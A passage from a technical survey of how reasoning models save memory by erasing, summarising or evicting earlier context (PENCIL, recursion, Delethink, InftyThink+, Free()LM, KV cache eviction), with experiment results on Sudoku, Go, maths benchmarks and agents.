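The cuts may also have affected how closely PENCIL followed the solver. On QBF, where its longest context was only 649 tokens, all of its steps matched the solver's at every size. The share was 83% on SAT with ten variables and 78% on the five-house puzzle. PENCIL still got nearly all the answers right, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model carried out the search correctly.

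Yang and colleagues trained PENCIL and append-only models on QBF with no limit on context length. They could do this only for three to six variables, because append-only training ran out of memory on larger problems. PENCIL reached its best performance with less computation, and its advantage grew with the number of variables. The researchers counted only the computation used for attention, where a short context saves the most. For problems that fit in memory, the test shows that erasing reduces the computation needed for training, but not that it makes the trained model more accurate.

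Another test on the three-house puzzle varied the model size and the context window length. PENCIL did well with about 3 million parameters, even in a short window. The append-only model needed both more parameters and a longer window to perform comparably. This suggests that long contexts are harder to learn from even when they fit in the window.

### Sudoku with a summary every 512 tokens

Brösamle and Eckstein tested this on Sudoku, with enough room for the append-only models to see complete traces. They used a collection of about 4 million particularly difficult puzzles. Their solver picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, tries those digits in increasing order, and returns to the most recent choice with untried digits when any cell has no possible digits left.

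Each line of the trace names a cell and lists the digits still to try there. In one printed trace, the solver lists 2 and 5 for the top left cell. It tries 2, reaches a contradiction a few lines later, and lists the cell again with only 5.

In the version with summaries, the model writes about 512 tokens of this trace, then a summary, and continues from the summary alone. The summary contains the puzzle's given digits and the latest line for each cell on the current search path. The only sign of a failed branch in the summary is that the digit that led to it is no longer on the list.

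A 6-layer model with 19 million parameters learned to solve the puzzles this way. Adding a seventh or eighth layer hardly helped, and two more training runs from different random starting points also worked. An append-only model of the same size, trained on traces of up to 16,384 tokens, did badly even on puzzles whose traces were well below that length.

The append-only model failed even though it made more passes over the training puzzles than the summarising model. Both models trained on 20 billion tokens, but the repeated summaries make the same set of puzzles 38% longer, so the append-only model went through the set about one and a half times and the summarising model about once.

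Brösamle and Eckstein tried three remedies for the append-only model:

- Two more layers gave nearly perfect accuracy all the way to 16,384 tokens.
- Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones made no difference.
- Training on 50 billion tokens helped on shorter traces, but accuracy still fell sharply on longer ones.

For longer contexts, Brösamle and Eckstein's construction needs a larger network, while Merrill and Sabharwal's needs more precise numbers. The experiment supports using a larger network, at least for this task. But the 8-layer model also has a third more parameters than the 6-layer one, so the improvement may not come from depth. Brösamle and Eckstein note that a 6-layer model might still succeed with longer training and other settings.

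### Puzzles that take millions of tokens

The summarising models could also solve puzzles far harder than any they had trained on. For this test, Brösamle and Eckstein trained larger models, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, only on puzzles whose full traces were under a length limit. They tested the models on 10,000 random puzzles and on the 100 hardest, whose full traces have between 1.1 and 9.5 million tokens.

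| Longest trace in training | Random puzzles solved | Hardest 100 solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 99.34% | 69 |
| 4,096 tokens | 99.96% | 92 |
| 8,192 tokens | 99.97% | 91 |
| 16,384 tokens | 99.95% | 94 |

The model in the second row solved 92 puzzles that each take over 250 times as many tokens as its longest training trace. To do this, it must have made at most about one fatal mistake per 13 million tokens. Longer training traces did not clearly improve results, since differences of two or three puzzles in 100 could easily be chance.

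This works because a harder Sudoku takes more time but no more space. The grid always has 81 cells, and the summary has at most one entry per cell, however long the search has run. Judging by the sizes of the training sets, a summary averages roughly 110 tokens, so a segment that starts with one summary and ends with another is a little over 700 tokens long.

A training trace of 4,096 tokens has about eight such segments. Each trains the model to read a summary, continue the search and write the next summary. The ten-thousandth segment of a very hard puzzle is the same kind of task with different digits. The context doesn't show how long the search has been running, and the model doesn't need that information.

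An append-only model's context grows with every step, so it lacks this advantage. The append-only Sudoku models failed on puzzles with traces much longer than those in training, and their output became incoherent.

Brösamle and Eckstein call this effect constant-space generalisation, but it doesn't extend to every harder problem. A logical formula with more variables needs a longer search path and usually a longer prompt, so the context grows longer than any the model was trained on, even if the model erases all finished work.

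### The same proof in three kinds of context

In the work on recursive models, Yang and colleagues compared append-only chain-of-thought, PENCIL and recursion on Go positions from a 4 × 4 board. The model had to decide whether the player to move could force a win. A solver can prove a win by finding one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, but to prove a loss it has to show that every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position. The experiment left out positions with no such finite proof.

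All three models were 4-layer transformers with 3.2 million parameters, trained for the same number of updates on the same 80,000 positions and proofs. They differed only in how much of the proof they had in context. The append-only model had all of it, PENCIL had the unfinished subproofs and the results of finished ones, and the recursive model had only the current subproof.

| | Append-only | PENCIL | Recursive |
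|---|---|---|---|
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |
| Whole trace correct, new positions | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole trace correct, longer searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct final answer | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct final answer with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

For the second and third rows, the model predicted each token of the solver's trace from the correct text up to that point, so one mistake couldn't cause later ones. A trace counted as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly.

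The first two columns differ only in whether the context keeps finished subproofs. Removing them made almost no difference by this strict measure on new positions of ordinary length. Hiding the unfinished subproofs as well, as recursion does, raised accuracy by about 20 points. The recursive model also learned its training traces faster, and each model had a fixed number of updates, so part of the gap may reflect speed of learning.

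For the test on longer searches, Yang and colleagues trained new models on the positions with the shortest proofs and tested them on those with the longest. In append-only form, the traces averaged 677 tokens in training and 6,956 in the test. All three models did much worse, but the recursive model still got more than a third of the traces entirely right.

The lengths of its contexts help explain why. A recursive trace averaged 35 contexts in training and 316 in the test, but the number of new tokens per context only rose from about 29 to about 31. As in Sudoku, the longer problems mostly required more small tasks of the same kind. PENCIL's context, by contrast, grows whenever the search goes deeper.

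Recursion required more writing because the model has to put the board into each call. On the longer searches, its traces averaged 9,876 tokens, about 42% more than the append-only traces.

### Correct answers with invalid proofs

The last two rows of the table come from 256 new positions of ordinary length, for which the models wrote the whole proof themselves. The three models' final answers are almost equally accurate, but there are only two possible answers, and a model can reach the right one through a shortcut or a faulty search.

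Yang and colleagues therefore also replayed each proof. They required every move to be legal, every position to follow from the move before it, and every claimed win or loss to be correct. The append-only model lost 15 points under this check, PENCIL lost 6, and the recursive model lost 2.

PENCIL scored slightly lower than append-only chain-of-thought when it had to match the solver's trace token by token, but 9 points higher when it had to produce a valid proof. It may do better on proofs because it deletes its mistakes along with the rest of its finished steps.

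### Logic puzzles in ordinary language

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to solve satisfiability problems recursively. The problems were written as short stories, such as one about five scientists who must each decide whether to join a project. Every context contained the whole story and the choices made so far. The model went through the conditions one at a time, then either returned an answer or made a recursive call with one more choice added.

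Training covered only easy and medium problems with up to 15 variables. The table shows the recursive model's accuracy on 100 new problems at each level, along with published scores for two much larger models that were only prompted.

| Model | Easy, 4–19 conditions | Medium, 20–30 | Hard, 31–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
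| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |

This comparison provides little evidence about recursion itself, because the small model had trained on thousands of steps from a suitable solver, while the large models, which date from 2024 and 2025, had to find their own method. The experiment lacked the right control, which would have been a model fine-tuned on the same steps without erasing. The experiment does show that a pretrained language model can learn to make calls and return from them in ordinary text, after about eight hours of training on two graphics processors.

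The model scores 64% on hard problems, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but far below its 95% on medium ones. Harder problems lengthen the search, and they also lengthen each context because the model has to check more conditions than it ever did in training. By contrast, Sudoku and Go positions stay the same size however long the search takes.

### Getting the training examples right

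Dividing a trace into separate pieces creates a problem because some kinds of piece are much rarer than others. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes this for models that learn Sudoku from the traces of a simple Python program. As the puzzles got larger, traces for the "master" role made up a smaller share of the examples, and the model failed at that role. The remedy was to repeat those examples in the training set 5 times for the smallest puzzles, 20 times for the next size and 100 times for the largest.

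A more basic limitation is that each model in these experiments learns one solver's procedure for one kind of problem. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) instead trains a transformer to execute programs in a formal programming language. The model carries out one step at a time, and its context holds only what the next step requires. It scored 100% in a test on 216 programs for satisfiability problems, which took an average of 844 steps each. Someone still has to write the program, but the model learns the rules of the language, so in principle it can run a new algorithm without new training.

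## Large reasoning models that restart from a summary or delete text

The small models in the previous section learned from a solver that specified which text to keep. Unfamiliar maths problems usually have no such solver, so a model that erases its reasoning has to learn what it will need later from a training signal based on the final answer. The most common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

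### Restarting from the last few thousand tokens

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, use a very simple rule for what to keep. Their method, Delethink, has four steps:

1. The model reads the question and writes up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, a program clears the context and puts back the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens.
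3. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model finishes or reaches a limit on the number of chunks.

With five chunks, the model can reason for 24,000 tokens in a context of little more than 8,000. The program recomputes the keys and values of the carried text after each reset, so the model can use earlier reasoning only if the carried text states it.

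The base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model from early 2025. It trained for 1,000 steps on about 40,000 competition maths problems, making eight attempts each time it was given a problem. A correct answer within the limit earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Every chunk of an attempt received the same reward. The model earned more reward when the end of one chunk contained what the next chunk needed, although nobody told it to write a summary.

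Aghajohari and colleagues trained the same model in a single 24,000-token context for comparison. Delethink scored higher on three sets of competition problems and about the same on science questions and programming. When the researchers let both models think for longer than in training, the single-context model stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while Delethink kept improving up to 128,000, probably because a late chunk looks much like an early one, as with the Sudoku summaries.

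The method also worked on models that had never trained with it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME, an American maths competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Untrained model | AIME 2024, one context | AIME 2024, chunks | AIME 2025, one context | AIME 2025, chunks | GPQA, one context | GPQA, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 29.3 | 37.2 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 34.6 |
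| R1-Distill 7B | 54.4 | 64.1 | 40.5 | 47.1 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 68.9 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

Some of the gain probably comes from longer thinking. The single-context runs stopped at 32,000 tokens, and a model with no record of how much it has written may take longer to finish. But extra tokens alone don't help. When the researchers added the word "Wait" to the 1.5B model's finished reasoning to make it continue, its AIME 2024 score fell to 24.6%.

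These models apparently need little of their earlier text to solve such problems. With 8,000-token chunks, their accuracy hardly changed whether the program carried over 1,000 tokens or 7,000. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model built for longer contexts, did better when the program carried over more text. When the chunks shrank to 2,000 tokens, the untrained R1-Distill models rarely reached an answer.

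### Why the cost grows linearly

Suppose a trace has *T* tokens, each chunk has *C*, and *m* of those come from the previous chunk. Leaving out the question, each chunk after the first adds *C* − *m* new tokens, so the trace takes about *T*/(*C* − *m*) chunks. A chunk takes about *C*²/2 query–key comparisons per query head, including those for the carried text. The total is therefore about

*T* · *C*² / (2(*C* − *m*)).

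Since *C* and *m* are fixed, this is proportional to *T*. When the program carries over half a chunk, it comes to *T* · *C*, compared with *T*²/2 for a single context. For Delethink's settings, the exact numbers of chunks give these totals:

| Trace length | Chunks | Comparisons in one context | Comparisons in chunks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 5 | 288 million | 160 million | 1.8 times |
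| 96,000 | 23 | 4.6 billion | 0.74 billion | 6.3 times |
| 1 million | 249 | 500 billion | 8 billion | 63 times |

The total saving is smaller because the rest of the network processes most tokens twice, once when the model writes them and once when the next chunk carries them over. For the 1.5B model, up to about 30,000 tokens, Delethink needs slightly more arithmetic than a single context. At a million tokens, it needs one-seventeenth as much.

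Carrying over less text reduces the repeated work. A trace of about 44,000 tokens takes six chunks if the program carries 1,000 tokens from each chunk to the next, and 37 if it carries 7,000.

Reasoning in chunks can be faster even when it needs more arithmetic, because a shorter KV cache lets a processor handle more attempts at once. A Delethink training step took 215 seconds, compared with 249 for the single-context model. For traces averaging about 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on one H100 processor would take 7 months with Delethink and 27 months without it. They also trained a model for 150 further steps with a 96,000-token limit. It solved 49% of AIME 2024 problems, using 36,000 tokens on average.

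Compute stays linear only if larger problems don't need larger chunks. A fixed chunk size also caps the memory, which has the consequences described in the section on fixed windows.

### Learning to write a summary

Delethink can cut the reasoning in the middle of a calculation. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose when to end each round of reasoning and what to pass on to the next. In each round, the model sees the question and its latest summary, reasons, and writes either a new summary or the final answer.

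The model first has to learn this format. Yan and colleagues cut existing reasoning traces at sentence boundaries into segments of up to 6,000 tokens and had another model summarise each one in at most 1,000 tokens. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning with up to five rounds per attempt.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't teach a model which facts matter, because it rewards a summary for resembling an example. The model that wrote the example had no information about whether the reasoning would lead to a correct answer, and it may have left out something that a weaker model needs to continue. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for summaries from which it can reach correct answers.

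This signal is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same credit. If the answer three rounds later is correct, a poor first summary that happened to do no harm gets the same reward as a good one.

Yan and colleagues also trained some models with a reward for finishing in fewer rounds. A correct answer after *n* rounds received 1 − ((*n* − 1)/5)², or 0.84 for three rounds and 0.36 for five. A wrong answer received zero, so the model couldn't raise its reward by giving up early. When they tried steeper penalties for extra rounds, accuracy fell late in training because the models stopped before they had reasoned enough.

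The table shows results for the same 1.5B base model that Delethink used, after reinforcement learning.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens per AIME 2024 problem | Seconds per AIME 2024 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context | 38.8% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 18,260 | 175 |
| Summaries | 50.9% | 35.8% | 37.5% | 23,360 | 103 |
| Summaries, reward for fewer rounds | 44.0% | 32.9% | 35.5% | 13,130 | 58 |

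The summarising model wrote more tokens but took less time because each round had a short context. In these tests it could write up to 8,000 tokens per round, so its context peaked at roughly 9,000 tokens plus the question. The other model could write up to 32,000 tokens in one context. But over ten rounds the summarising model could write up to 80,000 tokens in total, so the accuracy comparison partly reflects its larger allowance.

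The advantage was much smaller for a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Summaries raised its AIME 2024 score from 50.3% to 52.3% and its average over four benchmarks from 57.1% to 58.7%. The model still answered about twice as fast with summaries.

Summaries add some attention computation because each one appears at the end of one round and again at the start of the next. With *n* full segments of 6,000 tokens and summaries of 1,000, attention takes about 1.8/*n* times as much computation as in a single context. Three rounds take about 59% as much, and ten take about 18%. Training steps also became faster, taking about 225 seconds instead of 300 or more.

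Yan and colleagues changed one part of the process at a time to find out what the model had learned. Forcing the trained model to summarise after every 5,000 tokens lowered its AIME 2024 score from 50.9% to 48.4%. Replacing its summaries with ones from the model that wrote the training examples also lowered the score to 48.4%. Before reinforcement learning, these outside summaries had raised accuracy from 29.5% to 32.4%. So the model had learned to write summaries that suited its own reasoning, although both effects are small next to the total improvement of 21 points.

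InftyThink+ also beat Delethink's published AIME scores throughout training. Both used the same base model and reinforcement learning problems, but InftyThink+ had the extra fine-tuning stage, so the difference can't be attributed to summaries alone.

### Naming passages to delete

A summary replaces everything, including text that was worth keeping word for word. In *Free()* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model instead deletes selected passages and leaves the rest unchanged.

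The Free()LM system pauses the reasoning every 5,000 tokens and switches on an adapter, a small set of additional weights. With the adapter on, the model reads its own reasoning and lists passages to delete. It gives only the first and last few words of each, so even a very long passage takes little writing to delete. A program then removes the passages, the adapter switches off, and the reasoning continues.

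To train the adapter, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest passages to delete from 1,000 maths traces. They tested each of about 8,000 suggestions by having a model continue the reasoning eight times with the passage and eight times without it. They kept a suggestion only if accuracy was at least as high without the passage, which left 6,648 examples.

With only eight attempts on each side, this test lets many harmful deletions through. If a deletion lowered the chance of success from 80% to 70%, it would still pass about 43% of the time. The filter is better at catching deletions that ruin a solution than ones that make success slightly less likely.

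Free()LM improved the average score over six difficult benchmarks for all three Qwen3 models:

| Base model | Ordinary reasoning | With deletion | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 48.1% | −21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.5% | 62.3% | −12% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.2% | 70.5% | −26% |

The largest model had a window of 128,000 tokens for ordinary reasoning and 64,000 with deletion. An adapter trained on the 8B model also worked as a separate deletion service for the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It raised that model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 83.5% to 85.9% and cut response length by 46%.

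Deletion may help partly by preventing loops. Qwen3-8B filled its context window in 31 of 480 attempts at AIME problems, and in 26 of those it was repeating itself by then.

Zheng and colleagues report a larger gain on questions for which the ordinary 235B model wrote over 80,000 tokens. The ordinary model got none of them right, while Free()LM got about 50% right according to the paper's abstract and 28% according to its conclusion. There were few such questions, and selecting them this way favours Free()LM because very long traces are often attempts that have gone wrong. Even a second attempt by the ordinary model would probably do better than its first.

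Deletion saved memory but took longer. On one benchmark, the 235B model's KV cache shrank from 6.1 to 3.3 GB per question, while the time rose from 353 to 552 seconds. The model has to write the deletion commands, reprocess the text after each gap, and sometimes redo work that it shouldn't have deleted. Zheng and colleagues estimate that editing the cache directly would reduce the extra time from 56% to about 20%, but they haven't built this into their serving software.

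Free()LM also doesn't guarantee linear cost. If the adapter finds little to delete, the context keeps growing.

### Losing a fact that matters later

Suppose a model tries to solve an equation, derives that *n* must be odd, and then abandons the approach. A reasonable summary would say only that the approach failed. If a later argument depends on *n* being odd, the model has to derive this again, and the summary may give no hint that it should. The summary was written before that argument existed, so there was no way to tell that the fact was worth keeping.

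Training can teach a model what kinds of facts tend to be useful, but not which one a particular problem will require. All three methods keep the original question, so in principle the model can derive a lost fact again. Doing so takes more tokens, and the model will miss the answer if it runs out of them or never tries to rederive the fact.

In a geometry example from Zheng and colleagues, Gemini was prompted to delete redundant text and removed a passage that set up coordinates for finding a circle. The reasoning model still needed the coordinates and immediately wrote almost the same passage again. Across the six benchmarks, Gemini's deletions raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 1.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the trained adapter.

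Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task on which Delethink would fail and chose crosswords, where the model has to remember every word it has filled in. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B without Delethink training. On 7 × 7 puzzles, both models did about as well reasoning in chunks as in a single context, but on 14 × 14 puzzles they did worse in chunks.

Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the grid and the words may not fit in the carried text. But a 14 × 14 grid has only 196 squares, so a bare copy would easily fit into a few thousand tokens. More likely, the untrained models didn't copy out the grid before each reset, so they lost the words they had found earlier. Training might fix this, but the researchers didn't try it.

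Yan and colleagues expect summaries to help less when reasoning has no clear stages or when its parts depend closely on one another. Their benchmarks cover maths, science and short programs, and none was designed to require a large memory.

### Keeping results outside the context

Another remedy is to store results outside the context, so that erasing it doesn't destroy them. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* does this with RCMEM, which extends the PENCIL rule with commands to read and write a table. As in memoisation, the model writes each answer to the table under the subproblem's name. If the same subproblem comes up again, the model opens a call with a read command, the program supplies the stored answer, and the usual reduction leaves only that answer in the context.

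One test was the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Taking an item of weight 3 and skipping items of weight 1 and 2 leaves the same capacity as doing the reverse. Both choices lead to the same subproblem, which PENCIL solves twice because it has erased the first solution's working and has no record of which subproblem the answer belonged to. In the worst case, this repetition makes the trace exponentially long, while a table of solved subproblems keeps the number of steps polynomial in the number of distinct subproblems and the links between them.

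The experiments used tiny models trained on algorithm-generated traces, as in the previous section. With eight items and a 512-token window, a model with 3.17 million parameters solved 5.6% of problems with append-only chain-of-thought, 92.6% with PENCIL and 95.6% with RCMEM. With ten items, RCMEM took about half as long as PENCIL.

Another test used RCMEM's traces for both methods but turned off the table for one, so the model had to guess the stored values. With ten items, accuracy was 91.8% with the table and 63.8% without it, so shorter training traces cannot explain all of the improvement.

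The table doesn't help when there is no repeated work to avoid. On a shortest-path problem whose algorithm never solves a subproblem twice, RCMEM took about three times as long as PENCIL, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

A knapsack subproblem can be named by the items left and the remaining capacity, but it is less clear how a model should label an observation in an unfinished proof so that it can find it again. *Canvas-of-Thought* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty for visual problems by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep their current solution in an editable web page and discard each written thought after use.

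### Compaction in coding agents

The summary commands in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI apply the same idea to long programming sessions, which developers call compaction. It resembles a round of InftyThink+, except that the text being summarized also contains the user's instructions, file contents and program output.

If the summary leaves out a file's contents or a test result, the agent can reopen the file or rerun the test. But it can't work out by reasoning that the user asked it an hour ago to leave a certain function alone. If the summary omits that request and no file records it, the agent may change the function without any sign that something is missing. InftyThink+ doesn't face this risk because it puts the complete question back into every round.

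The timing of a summary may matter too. In one test, forcing InftyThink+ to summarise every 5,000 tokens lowered its scores on maths problems by between one and three points. An agent that compacts whenever its window is nearly full also does so based on length, and an interruption halfway through a change to several files could do more damage.

The context-folding experiments roughly measure how summaries affect an agent's results. The agent that summarised scored only slightly lower than the one with a single very long context. But the task was research rather than programming, and the summarising agent had trained to work with its own summaries.

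## Removing entries from the cache instead of the text

The methods described so far shorten the text that the model reads. Another method, called eviction, leaves the text alone and deletes keys and values from the KV cache, which is what takes up the memory. Eviction requires no summary or recomputation, and many versions work on models that weren't trained for it.

Each layer has its own cache entries, so a system can drop a token's entry in one layer and keep the one in another. After that, no text matches exactly what the model can still attend to.

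### One eviction step

*Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the general procedure. A system with a budget of *K* entries scores every entry, keeps the *K* highest and deletes the rest. The model then continues until the cache exceeds the budget again. An entry can't come back after eviction, as *Cache What Lasts* (2025) points out. Some other systems store the full cache and read only part of it at each step, which saves time but lets the cache keep growing.

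Most methods score a cache entry by the attention it receives. H2O, a common baseline from 2023, adds up all the attention an entry has received so far. SnapKV counts only attention from recent tokens. R-KV also lowers the score of entries whose keys resemble many other keys, because reasoning models often repeat themselves.

Entries with low scores can matter collectively. Suppose an attention head gives 5% of its weight to each of ten tokens and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 tokens. Each of the thousand gets 0.05%, but deleting them all removes half of the weighted average and doubles the weight of the other ten. *ResKV* (2026) identifies this as a general risk of eviction. Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine simulation relies on a head of this kind to find the machine's position.

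### Learning what to evict from the final answer

Li, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Garbage Collection*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason and evict at the same time. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which Delethink also used. In the first experiment, an eviction round took place every 256 tokens:

1. In each layer, the system measures how much attention the five latest tokens pay to each entry.
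2. It averages these scores over blocks of 32 neighbouring entries.
3. It keeps a set share of the blocks, which training gradually lowers to half, and deletes the others.
4. The model continues from the remaining entries.

The prompt has no special protection, so the system can evict parts of the question too.

During training, the system adds random noise to the scores, so different attempts at a problem evict different blocks. As in Delethink, the only reward is for a correct final answer, but here that reward influences which blocks the system evicts as well as which tokens the model generates. The method needs no extra parameters because it computes the scores from the model's own queries and keys.

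The first test was Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. The trained model solved 49.6% of 1,024 new problems with a peak cache 2.4 times smaller than without eviction. The best of four fixed eviction rules solved 21.2% at the same eviction rate.

That comparison favours the trained method, because the fixed rules ran on a model that had trained with a full cache. A better control is a model that trained with eviction but received no training signal for its eviction choices, and it solved 35.7%. Roughly half of the 28-point lead therefore seems to come from adapting to a reduced cache, and half from learning what to evict.

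Li and colleagues also trained the model on a large set of maths problems and tested it on the AMC and AIME competitions. With a peak cache two to three times smaller, it came close to a model that trained and ran without eviction. But this test counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct, which can hide lower accuracy on single attempts. With a peak cache three to five times smaller, the model still beat the fixed rules on all three sets of problems. The ranking of the fixed rules varied by task. SnapKV, for example, failed on Countdown but did reasonably well on the competitions.

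### Dropping sentences and reasoning steps

Scoring tokens one by one tends to leave fragments in the cache. Tian and colleagues show an example in which a model evaluates (1 + 2*i*)6 − 3*i* while using R-KV. The cache kept scattered pieces of the answer, 6 + 9*i*, and the model rechecked it eight times and wrote 1,517 tokens. In their tests, token-level eviction often produced longer outputs than a full cache did, which reduces the saving.

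SkipKV compares sentences and, when two are nearly identical, evicts the earlier one first. It also adjusts the model's hidden activations to discourage rechecking, and it processes prompts of similar length together so that padding takes up less of the cache budget. On AIME 2024, the full method solved four to six more of the 30 problems than R-KV, depending on the budget, but the sentence comparison accounted for only one of those additional problems.

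In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) score tokens by interrupting the model. About every 200 tokens, the system inserts an instruction to stop thinking and summarise, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. It measures the attention from this marker to each earlier token and evicts tokens from the lowest-scoring passages first. It then removes the instruction, and the model continues.

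With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 57.9% to 63.4%, but the cache shrank by only 3%. Some of the gain may be due to chance. On AIME 2025, the model solved 11 of 30 problems with the method and 7 with the full cache, but it solved 10 with random eviction. When Choi and colleagues fixed the cache at half or a quarter of its usual size, accuracy fell below the full-cache level, and the method beat the next-best rule by less than one point.

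*StepKV* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching for information. Each step consists of a thought, an action and the result. StepKV scores a step higher if its result is usable and new, and lower if its action repeats an earlier one. It raises the score again when later results overlap with the step's own. A token's priority combines its step's score with the attention the token receives.

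The table compares the three methods with rules that score individual tokens. None of them retrains the model. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several articles, and only exact answers count as correct.

| Method | Model and test | Full cache | Reduced cache | Token-level rule, same budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Think Clearly* | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 42.6% | 40.2% at half size, 36.0% at a quarter | H2O: 39.2%, 34.6% |
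| SkipKV | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 50.0% at 37%, 50.0% at 20% | R-KV: 36.7%, 36.7% |
| StepKV | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | 26.4% | 23.2% at half size, 18.1% at 20% | H2O: 12.0%, 1.5% |

The token-level rule does far worse in the agent test than in the maths tests. To find out why, Feng and colleagues recorded which step each evicted token came from. H2O and a similar rule evicted tokens from throughout the earlier trajectory, and a newly completed step could lose much of its content within the next one or two steps.

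They then reran the agents with selected steps removed. Removing the latest completed step lowered accuracy the most. Removing the one before it also lowered accuracy substantially, as did keeping only the two latest steps, so the agents needed both recent and older steps.

These tests removed whole steps, so they don't show that scattered deletions are worse than deleting the same number of tokens in one piece. A more informative comparison had StepKV rank tokens by attention alone, which lowered its score by 5.6 points on HotpotQA and by 15.6 points on a similar set of questions.

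### What the remaining vectors still contain

PENCIL and systems that restart from a summary recompute the cache entries for the text that replaces the erased steps. After that, the erased steps can influence later tokens only through the replacement text.

Eviction skips this recomputation, so beyond the first layer the surviving entries may still carry information from evicted tokens. They have plenty of room for it, since one token's entries take up about a million bits in the 8-billion-parameter model from the section on memory costs, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits.

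The most direct evidence comes from *MEMENTO*, in which Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The system evicts the block's cache entries but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. For Qwen3-32B, this roughly halved the peak cache size on AIME 2026, and accuracy fell from 75.2% to 72.6%.

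In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept the text of every summary but recomputed its cache entries without the block. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, so the model must have been using information found only in the original cache vectors. The size of the drop is specific to this model, which trained with that information available and so had less need to put everything into words than a model that always restarts from text.

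In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block and trained a small network to read the digits from the cache entries of different summaries. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

| Summary | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| of the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| of the next block, after the eviction | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| of the block before the passcode | about 10% | about 10% |

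The model wrote the second row's summary after the system had evicted the passcode's own entries, so the digits could have reached it only through the previous summary's entries. Most of the information about the digits was in the deeper layers, as one would expect if each layer passes on what earlier layers gathered.

Two studies found the same effect in text that a model reads rather than writes. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, changed one field in a prompt and found that the field's own entries accounted for less than 1% of the model's decision. The entries of later tokens already contained the conclusion. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, gave a model a long text with two different numbers for the same name, deleted the first number's entries and asked for the name's number. Simply deleting the entries could fail completely. Exact deletion requires the model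 to reprocess everything after the deleted passage.

The leftover information can help reasoning, since the model gets some extra memory without writing more tokens. It is a problem when the aim is to remove a false statement or a malicious instruction. It also makes the visible text an incomplete record of what the model is working from. If a server discards the cache and rebuilds it from the summaries, the model continues from a different state, as in the recomputation experiment.

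### Why a fifth of the cache is still order *t*

Most of these methods shrink the cache by a constant factor. StepKV keeps a fixed share of the trajectory, so its cache grows as the trajectory does. MEMENTO keeps every summary, and in its training data a summary is about a sixth as long as its block, so its cache also grows, but more slowly.

For the 20-cell counter, a method that keeps 20% of the append-only cache would still need 69 GB to hold about 520,000 tokens. This is far more than memory of order *s*, since only 20 tokens matter.

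In Neural Garbage Collection, the cache size levels off. If the system evicts half of the entries after every 256 new tokens, the cache holds 256 entries before the first eviction, 384 before the second and 448 before the third, approaching a limit of 512. In general, the limit is the number of tokens between evictions divided by the fraction evicted, regardless of the trace's length. On a trace of a million tokens, the cache would be about 2,000 times smaller than with append-only chain-of-thought.

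But this limit comes from two settings the designers chose, and it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. As with any fixed window, the model will fail on a problem that needs more memory than the cache can hold. The tests also don't show how well the model would do on long traces, because its responses were at most 1,024 tokens long on Countdown and 3,850 on the maths competitions.

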